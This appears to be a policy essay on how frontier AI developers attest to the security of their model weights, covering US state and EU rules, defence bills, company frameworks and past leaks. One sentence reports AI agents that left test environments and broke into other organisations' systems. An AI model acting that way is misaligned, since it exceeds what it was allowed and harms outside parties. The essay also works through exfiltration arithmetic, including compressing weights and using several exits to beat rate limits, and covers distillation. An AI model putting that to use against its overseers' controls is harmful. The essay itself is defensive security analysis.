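All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but their definitions include the theft of model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other kinds of incident involve harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or a model that deceives its developer. A theft by people that causes no harm fits none of these categories.

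California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois therefore don't start in the case that matters most for weight security. They might start years later, if somebody used the stolen model to cause an injury and Fellbank found out which model it was. By then it would be too late for the government to warn other developers about the method of theft. Securities rules might force a listed company to disclose the theft sooner, but their purpose is to inform investors.

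The definition also makes the published frameworks weaker evidence of developers' security. If developers had to report every confirmed theft, a regulator could compare the thefts with what each company had claimed about its defences. Without those reports, a framework can look as good after the weights are stolen as it did before. The state legislatures could fix this by removing the death or injury requirement for thefts of complete weights and keeping the reports confidential.

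California's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that also covers property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't affect which thefts a company must report.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains what adequate protection involves. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

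Under that chapter, a developer sets a "security goal" that specifies the attackers its defences should withstand. The goal must cover outsiders other than states, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. This improves on the American laws because it makes the developer disclose which attackers it assumes, and the rest of its security depends on that assumption. But the code doesn't list states among the attackers the goal must cover, so a developer could try to leave them out by claiming not to expect them, although that claim would be hard to defend for a frontier model.

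The code then lists measures for reaching the goal. The developer should keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypt them, restrict and review access, check the backgrounds of people who could reach them, and bring in outside security reviewers. The developer may substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives. Fellbank's forgotten copy on a research server would breach the first measure, and an official could find the breach by comparing the register with the servers.

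Before putting a model on the market, the developer normally sends the AI Office a report. It describes the security goal, the measures, how the measures meet the goal, and how far they match outside guidance. The code gives RAND's study of model weights as an example of such guidance, so European officials can compare a developer's claims with a known scale. The regulator receives this detail in confidence, and the public may see only a summary, whereas under the American state laws everybody gets the same general description.

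Under the code, a developer should also send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights, even if nobody was injured.

The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026 and sent out information requests that month. The requests resemble the demands that Ofcom sends to British phone companies, and a reply to one is the closest European equivalent of an attestation. The Commission can fine a developer for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer if the developer was negligent, whereas the American states exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. The Commission's power to send in experts focuses on access to the model, so it is less clear how it would check physical security, such as a locked server room.

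The maximum fines differ greatly. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue, while a European fine of 3 per cent of turnover could reach $1.5 billion. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but a security chief can make a stronger case for funding by citing the European figure.

### Security as a condition of defence contracts

Section 1513 of the defence act for 2026 sets the most demanding security goal of the American laws covered here. It requires the defence secretary to write a security framework for AI that the department buys, and the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) explicitly includes model weights. The framework must prioritise the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", such as those used for intelligence work or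 commanding troops. The department must then require contractors to follow the framework.

Congress told the department to build on its existing contractor certification programme as far as feasible. The next phase of that programme's outside assessments is suspended, so for now the framework would rely largely on self-assessment and a senior official's yearly affirmation.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the existing programme also began with a provision in a defence act and took years to come into effect. The department had to give Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published the update or the framework. Until it publishes the framework, the section doesn't change what any developer has to state.

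Congress also told the secretary to weigh the downsides of slowing AI development, and to tailor the rules narrowly to the technology each contractor handles. Narrow tailoring could create a problem if Fellbank keeps one copy of a model on a secure government network and another on its commercial servers. The weights are identical, so a thief would take the less protected copy. The framework would need to cover every copy of any model the department uses, even though most of Fellbank's customers have nothing to do with defence.

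In September 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, which would make large AI contractors report on their security much more often. It would apply to companies that have or want defence AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

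These contractors would report how they vet staff, control access, deal with insider threats and prevent theft of weights. They would have to disclose known or suspected thefts, spying and sabotage, and notify the department within 72 hours if anything posed an acute national security risk. The theft of Fellbank's weights would clearly qualify if the company had a large enough contract.

Contractors would recertify the information at least every 90 days. If a control fails at a random time, the next certification is on average six months away under a yearly rule and about 45 days away under this one. The shorter interval wouldn't help much if staff simply approved last quarter's text, and the reported provisions include no outside audit. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking each quarter for a few current figures, such as how many people can read the weights and how many copies exist.

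The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and doesn't appear to have moved since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The defence act for 2027 could carry similar provisions, but negotiators were still working on it on 1 December. The AI additions described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concern chip exports to China.

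### The White House accord and the federal drafts

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as an arrangement for the companies to police themselves.

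Executives did at least sign it, which the state laws don't require. But they signed a promise about what their companies would do, and an attestation is a claim about what a company has already done. If Fellbank's chief executive promises to appoint an auditor, nobody can show the next day that the promise was false. A more useful version would have each executive sign again after a year, stating which auditor the company had appointed and what it had let the auditor see.

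Two federal drafts would go further. One of them, the Great American AI Act, would require audits twice a year. That frequency is reasonable because a frontier developer may release several models in a year, but there are hardly enough qualified auditors for one audit a year. If requiring two audits meant that each was only a shallow review of documents, one thorough audit would be better.

The other is the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking it to expand incident reporting and add audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her version would override only less strict state laws. A federal law that overrode every state law could abolish Illinois's audit, the only compulsory one, before it began. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which may improve the bill's chances next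 year, though Trump could still veto it.

### The signature that California gave up

Of these bills, SB 1047 came closest to requiring a conventional security attestation. Each year the developer would have sent the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have had to explain how the signatory had verified compliance, which materials they had reviewed and which outsiders they had relied on. An officer who had simply trusted the security team would have had to disclose that.

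The bill would also have required "reasonable" protection against "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's usual term for state hackers and others of similar skill. A yearly outside audit would have supported the statement, and the Attorney General could have read the unredacted report. Illinois' audit clause is similar in many respects, including the lead auditor's signature, but does not give the Attorney General a right to read the unredacted report.

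Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The first objection is weaker for theft of weights than for most other risks, since expensive models are the ones a nation-state most wants to steal. The second is a fair criticism of any attestation that nobody checks, but SB 1047 provided for more checking than the law that replaced it. Newsom then set up a working group, whose recommendations led to SB 53. A California Legislature analysis calls the newer bill "much narrower" and its approach "very light-touch".

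In January 2025, the Commerce Department took a different approach, issuing a rule on exports of advanced AI chips and the weights of closed models. The rule set security conditions for large overseas data centres and for storing controlled weights. A company that couldn't meet them risked losing access to chips, a harsher penalty than a $1 million fine. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Neither this rule nor the requirement for officers to sign ever went into operation, so there is no evidence of whether officers would have signed honestly or whether the threat of losing chips would have improved security.

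### Disclosure or binding standards

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes the best case for the current approach. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 deals with this by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and publish evidence about them. Governments can then verify the claims and write better rules later. One of the report's contributors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but the argument still deserves an answer.

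Disclosure under SB 53 works better for testing models than for guarding weights. Outside researchers can examine a published safety test, repeat parts of it and criticise the method. They can't do this with a security plan that the developer has good reason to redact, and a theft of weights that hurts nobody produces no report. SB 53 will therefore probably produce the least evidence about weight security, where California needs it most. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity for assessment and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

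Supporters of binding standards also point out that a developer bears only part of the harm when its model is stolen. The company loses a commercial advantage, but the public faces whatever the thief does with the model. A developer in a close race may therefore spend less on security than the public would want, and still describe its security truthfully in its framework. Disclosure doesn't correct this unless customers or investors punish weak security, which they can't easily recognise from a paragraph about best practice.

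Nobody yet knows how to write a reliable standard for stopping the strongest states. RAND's experts disagreed about the upper security levels, and the SL5 draft still lacks important numbers. If a legislature made the draft compulsory now, developers might have to spend heavily on measures that don't work, and few inspectors would be able to tell. The working groups under SB 813 could help California answer some of these questions.

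This uncertainty is a much weaker excuse at the lower levels, where the experts largely agreed. Requiring developers to keep a register of every copy of the weights, use a second login factor for everyone who can access them, and name a class of attacker would not lock anyone into the wrong technology. An inspector could check the first two confidentially within days. States could require all three now and leave measures against the strongest intruders to the slower process of disclosure and experiment. Illinois could start with a smaller change by letting its Attorney General read unredacted copies of the audit reports it already requires.

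## Judging what a frontier developer attests about its model weights

Since the state laws let developers describe their security in their own words, a reader should look first for the attackers that a description leaves out. Anthropic is the most explicit about these omissions. In its February 2026 risk report, it says its security programme protects the weights of its potentially dangerous models against most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. It calls this standard ASL-3, which is a level on its own scale and not the same as RAND's SL3. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes about ten other groups with state-like resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

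Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as an insider who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition doesn't depend on skill or motive, so the standard doesn't cover an ordinary researcher who can ask for an hour's access. It also doesn't cover most of the people who could copy the weights most easily.

This exclusion used to be narrower. Until May 2025, Anthropic's safety policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The company first put the standard into effect that same month (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic published the change, but anyone who followed only the label "ASL-3" would have missed it.

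Anthropic's February report lists ten controls, including limits on outbound data, approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to the weights, hardware login keys, and fresh logins every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. According to a security specialist's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the August edition also lists ten, but Anthropic has redacted caveats on six without identifying which six. So a reader can't tell, for example, whether a second employee's approval is required for every copy of the weights or only for some.

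Anthropic also says in August that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. This is good evidence about its own weaknesses but poor evidence about its competitors' defences, which it can't inspect. thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that ASL-3 is no longer good enough, because the company now has an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which is itself available only to invited customers.

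Anthropic's published roadmap sets a target of July 2027 for completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. The company is separately researching ways to resist the world's best-resourced attackers. Parts of the public roadmap are redacted, but Anthropic shares the full text with all full-time employees (Anthropic, 2026), so they could notice if the company claimed to have met a goal it had missed.

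### What the other developers say

The frameworks that the other four companies published in 2025 contain less about weights.

| Developer | Document | Protection it describes | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and GPT-5 system card (August 2025) | Access control, hardened systems, limits on outbound data and monitoring, with no class of attacker | Not addressed as a class |
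| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Recommends RAND's SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that automate it | Included only at SL4 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Protection against hacking and theft, for the most dangerous models as far as is feasible and commercially practicable | Not addressed as a class |
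| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" | Outside the claim |

Google's framework is the easiest to compare with an outside standard because it uses RAND's scale, but its levels are recommendations for the whole field, not a statement of what Google has achieved. An officer could truthfully sign that "our framework recommends SL4" while the weights were protected only at SL2.

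OpenAI has since said that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states, according to a spokesperson quoted in October 2026 in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. This is a claim about spending, so it would still be true if a state stole the weights.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters couldn't verify it. Two years earlier, Belfield (2024) judged in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. If both accounts are right, the leading companies have improved but are still at least a full level short of stopping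 an ordinary state operation.

According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the same report, Anthropic accepts that it must invest more in defending against advanced state threats. OpenAI replied that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI. Neither answer specifies a security level that the public could hold the company to.

### What outsiders have checked

No developer appears to have published an outside assessment of how secure its model weights are against a named class of attacker. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and two international standards, but these are general standards with little in them about stopping a state attacker.

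Outsiders have examined other parts of Anthropic's safety case more closely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on AI systems that automate research and had access to some non-public material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk. The review shows that an outsider with private access can publicly disagree with a developer, though it doesn't show that the pages on weights are wrong. Since April 2026 Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The Trust would do well to request one on weight security.

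A reviewer could start with the cloud companies, because Anthropic claims protection against corporate spies but runs its models on other companies' computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic's essay, argues that teams at Amazon or Google could extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation, and that this vulnerability would break Anthropic's promise. Anthropic might answer that cloud engineers with access to the machines count as sophisticated insiders, whom the promise excludes. If so, it has kept the promise, but the promise covers much less than a customer would assume. Outsiders can't tell how easily those engineers could reach the weights.

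In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored what twelve companies promise in their written safety frameworks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

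Protection against theft falls under "risk treatment", where the median was 21 per cent. These scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A developer with excellent defences and a two-page framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for a young industry.

The comments on the frameworks' wording are more useful than the scores for judging an attestation. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its word. An officer could attest that the company complies with such a framework at almost no personal risk. Seven of the twelve frameworks also scored zero on internal audit, which would be the officer's most obvious source of evidence before signing.

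### Six claims in one sentence

Suppose Fellbank AI's security chief signs the statement "Our weights are protected against state intruders." Nobody can check that statement until it is broken into claims about particular things, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Who could check | How long it stays true | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage: all 14 copies are encrypted and on a register | The register, compared with a search of Fellbank's storage | An auditor | Until someone makes another copy | That the search covered every machine |
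| Access: twelve people can reach the weights, and none can copy them alone | Permission lists, approval records and a trial request | An auditor or attack tester | Until someone changes a permission | That an intruder can't forge a login or use an unknown flaw |
| Staff: Fellbank has vetted all twelve | Screening files and interviews | An auditor for the files, a government for intelligence records | Until someone bribes or threatens one of the twelve | That none of them works for a foreign service |
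| Suppliers: no supplier can copy the weights | Contracts, control of the encryption keys, and the cloud company's access logs | An auditor, if the suppliers cooperate | Until the next update or change of contractor | That the suppliers' own staff and products are sound |
| Chips: only approved software handles unencrypted weights | Hardware attestation | A program, every hour | Until the next check, or until someone publishes a new attack | That nobody has tampered with the hardware or stolen the manufacturer's keys |
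| Outbound data: at most 10 kilobytes a second leave the enclave | Inspection of the limiting device and an attempt to exceed the limit | An engineer on site | Until someone resets or bypasses the device | That there is no other way out |

The storage and access claims are mostly about Fellbank's own records and machines, so a competent auditor can make real progress on them. Finding a fifteenth copy would disprove the storage claim. For the trial request, one of the twelve tries to copy a small part of the weights without a colleague's approval, to see whether the system blocks it.

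The staff claim is much weaker than it looks, because an auditor can confirm that Fellbank interviewed three referees for each person but not that the referees told the truth.

To judge the supplier claim, the auditor should ask who holds the encryption keys and where the chips decrypt the weights. If the cloud company's administrators are able to read the memory of the machine that runs the model, and only a contract forbids it, the auditor is still relying on a promise.

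An attacker needs just one of the six claims to fail. A reader who is 90 per cent confident in each claim and treats them as independent should be only about 53 per cent confident that all six are true. Even if all six were true, they wouldn't establish the original sentence, because every entry in the last column describes something a state might do.

Fellbank's security chief could sign a more modest attestation without guessing: "On 1 December our auditor found 14 encrypted copies of the weights, all on our register, and 12 people with access, none of whom could copy the weights alone. We designed these measures against criminal groups. We have not tested them against a state, and our vetting would not detect a foreign agent with a clean record."

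### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The claim about outbound data is the only one of the six that can be reduced to a calculation. The time needed to copy the weights out is their size divided by the maximum outbound data rate. One terabyte takes about 11.6 days at one megabyte per second, or about 3.2 years at ten kilobytes per second.

Eleven days is short enough for an intruder to finish before anyone notices. A patient state could keep going even for 3.2 years, since Salt Typhoon kept its access to one network for over three years, but the stolen model would be old by then. RAND reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued for 3.2 years, training an equally good model would take about one twenty-seventh of the original computing power, so the thief might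 be better off training one than stealing it.

The thief can also shrink the weights before sending them out. If Fellbank stores each number in 16 bits, software inside the enclave could round it to four bits, usually with a modest loss of quality. That would cut the transfer time from 3.2 years to under ten months. A rate limit on each exit can also be misleading, because an intruder who can use 20 exits at ten kilobytes a second each would finish the full terabyte in 58 days. The attestation should therefore give the total rate for all exits and the size of the smallest usable copy.

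A low limit on outgoing data is much more practical in a research network than in a business. If 100,000 customers each receive about 200 bytes of text a second at the same time, the service has to send 20 megabytes a second, enough to transfer a terabyte in about 14 hours. Fellbank could divide the service among 1,000 enclaves that each send 20 kilobytes a second, so that copying the weights from any one of them would take about 19 months. An intruder inside several enclaves could still copy a different part from each.

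The limit also does not stop someone from physically removing a drive, copying weights stored elsewhere, using the model where it is, or sending out something as small as a login key.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can get much of what it wants through distillation, without breaking into the enclave that holds the weights. It trains its own model on the answers of the developer's model, and the new model picks up some of the older one's abilities. The competitor needs its own computers and a model to start from, and the copy is usually weaker.

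eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three agencies warned in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale. Anthropic published its own accusations the same month, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists Moonshot and DeepSeek among the firms Anthropic accused.

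Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in areas such as coding or hacking. If transcripts average 20 kilobytes, 10,000 of them total 200 megabytes, which could be sent in under six hours even with the limit of ten kilobytes per second. The limit applies to all output, whether it is a paying customer's answers or a competitor's training data.

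To make the transcripts less useful for training, Anthropic summarises the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text the original model produces between steps. In Anthropic's tests, these defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The company describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

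An officer could therefore truthfully attest that nobody has stolen the weights while a rival reproduces many of the model's abilities. Preventing rivals from doing this makes stealing the weights more attractive, as Anthropic points out. An attestation adequate for the attackers of 2026 may be inadequate a year later, even if nothing inside the company has changed.

### Thefts that have come to light

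In the clearest conviction, a jury in January 2026 found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of economic espionage for stealing confidential information about the company's AI technology to benefit businesses in China. Prosecutors said he copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The material described chips and the systems that link them. It ran to thousands of pages, but that is so little data compared with a set of weights that a strict limit on outbound data would hardly have slowed him down.

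On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The case, OpenAI's best known, has yet to reach a verdict. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him. Former employees told reporters they weren't surprised. Five people said staff had raised concerns since before late 2022, including that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, two months before the arrest.

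In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum and read employees' conversations about the company's technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. The public learned of the breach from a newspaper more than a year later.

Weights have also leaked through people who were allowed to have them. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. In early 2024 an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. No state is known to have been involved, and neither leaker had to defeat much security. Both cases support the storage claim's requirement for a complete register of copies, including those that partners hold.

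In April 2026 a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a software flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody took the weights, so an attestation covering only the weights would have stayed true throughout. The models themselves can also be a danger. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

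There is no publicly confirmed case of a government stealing a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a capable thief would hide the theft and the state laws rarely require a developer to report one.

### Whether an attestation helps against a state

The case for attestation rests on how states break in. Salt Typhoon used flaws that were years old, and Volt Typhoon relied heavily on stolen logins. If Fellbank's officer must sign for how many copies of the weights exist and how many people can reach them, someone has to count them. Removing any forgotten copies then pushes a state towards harder methods, so it has to be more selective about its targets.

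Developers can lose track of their own controls. For almost a year, until April 2026, Anthropic ran traffic from about 50,000 contractors without the filters that block dangerous biology questions, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. The lapse didn't involve weights, but a control on outbound data could also fail unnoticed. An officer who signed an attestation without a fresh test would have been honestly mistaken, so the example supports attestation only if someone tests the controls first.

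Sceptics reply that a state will take a harder route if the weights are valuable enough. They are right that Fellbank can't look up an applicant in intelligence files, learn which unknown flaws a foreign agency holds, or build a chip that resists physical attack, so those routes stay open even if it scores perfectly on everything else. Commercial pressure can also weaken the attestation itself. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", and an officer in such a company may find it easier to soften the wording than to delay a model.

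Much of this disagreement is about how badly states want the weights. If a frontier model is one of the hundred or more targets that a leading agency attacks each year, closing the easy routes may well lead the agency to pick other targets. If the model is one of a government's few top priorities, the agency will keep trying until it finds a route that the developer can't close. Public evidence doesn't settle which is the case, and the answer probably changes as models improve.

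Supporters of attestation have the better argument for now, because developers reportedly at or below SL3 still have ordinary security gaps to close. Their argument weakens as developers close those gaps, because the remaining routes to the weights are the ones a company can't check by itself.

### What government help would add

The experts who spoke to the *Financial Times* want AI companies to work more closely with the US government, which knows more about foreign intelligence services. Gekker and colleagues say this could include classified warnings about threats, vetting suited to AI work, and public money for defences that no company could justify commercially. The experts they consulted scored a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI highest for importance. No developer could attest to that protection, because only a government can threaten to retaliate.

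Senator Jim Banks, a sponsor of S. 5601, asked the Pentagon in October 2026 to find out which assets frontier developers consider most sensitive, how they control employees' access to them, and where their counterintelligence falls short. IANS reports that Banks cited the Google conviction in his letter and warned that an insider could steal weights or plant hidden flaws in systems that US forces use. He also asked for a briefing and an estimate of the money and staff needed, but the letter imposed no requirements.

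Government help would make more difference to Fellbank's claim about staff than to its other five. An agency could check the twelve names against its files and might find that one of them has a relative on a foreign intelligence service's payroll. But clearance doesn't guarantee that someone is trustworthy. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests in that time. Vetting files on every engineer with access to frontier weights would also be an attractive target for theft. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on more than 20 million people.

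Requiring clearance would also exclude many of the people who build the models, since foreign nationals generally can't get it. Fellbank might have to move good researchers off its best work or run two teams. The requirement could be worthwhile for the twelve people with access to the weights, but it would be hard to justify for the whole company.

Intelligence warnings are cheaper and probably the best place to start. The Littleton utility might not have found its intruders without the FBI's call, but the call came more than nine months after they got in. An agency may also hold back a warning that would reveal its source. For suppliers and chips, a government can offer money, large orders and its own testing laboratories, though new chips will still take years to arrive. Fellbank can count its copies, remove unnecessary access and limit outbound data without official help, and shouldn't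 postpone that work while waiting for it.

The government's record with its own secrets is mixed. In 2016 the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, and North Korean hackers later used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals and companies around the world. A developer can't reasonably attest that NSA advice makes its weights safe when the NSA couldn't keep its own hacking tools from leaking.

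Officials would have conflicting interests as well. The Pentagon reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and others in May 2026 to speed up military use of their models, so it has reasons not to delay a launch over security. An agency that helped design Fellbank's defences would also be reluctant to report that they don't work. A separate team should do the checking, for the same reason that an auditor shouldn't examine controls it sold to the client.

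A government could test its help on one willing developer before extending it to the whole industry. Cleared testers would first try to reach a set of dummy weights, using some of the methods they expect from foreign intelligence services. The developer would then receive a year of warnings, vetting and technical advice, and a different team would try again with the same time and budget. One trial couldn't prove that the weights were safe from a state, but if the second team reached the dummy weights as quickly as the first, the developer's officer would have good reason not to cite government help in the next attestation.
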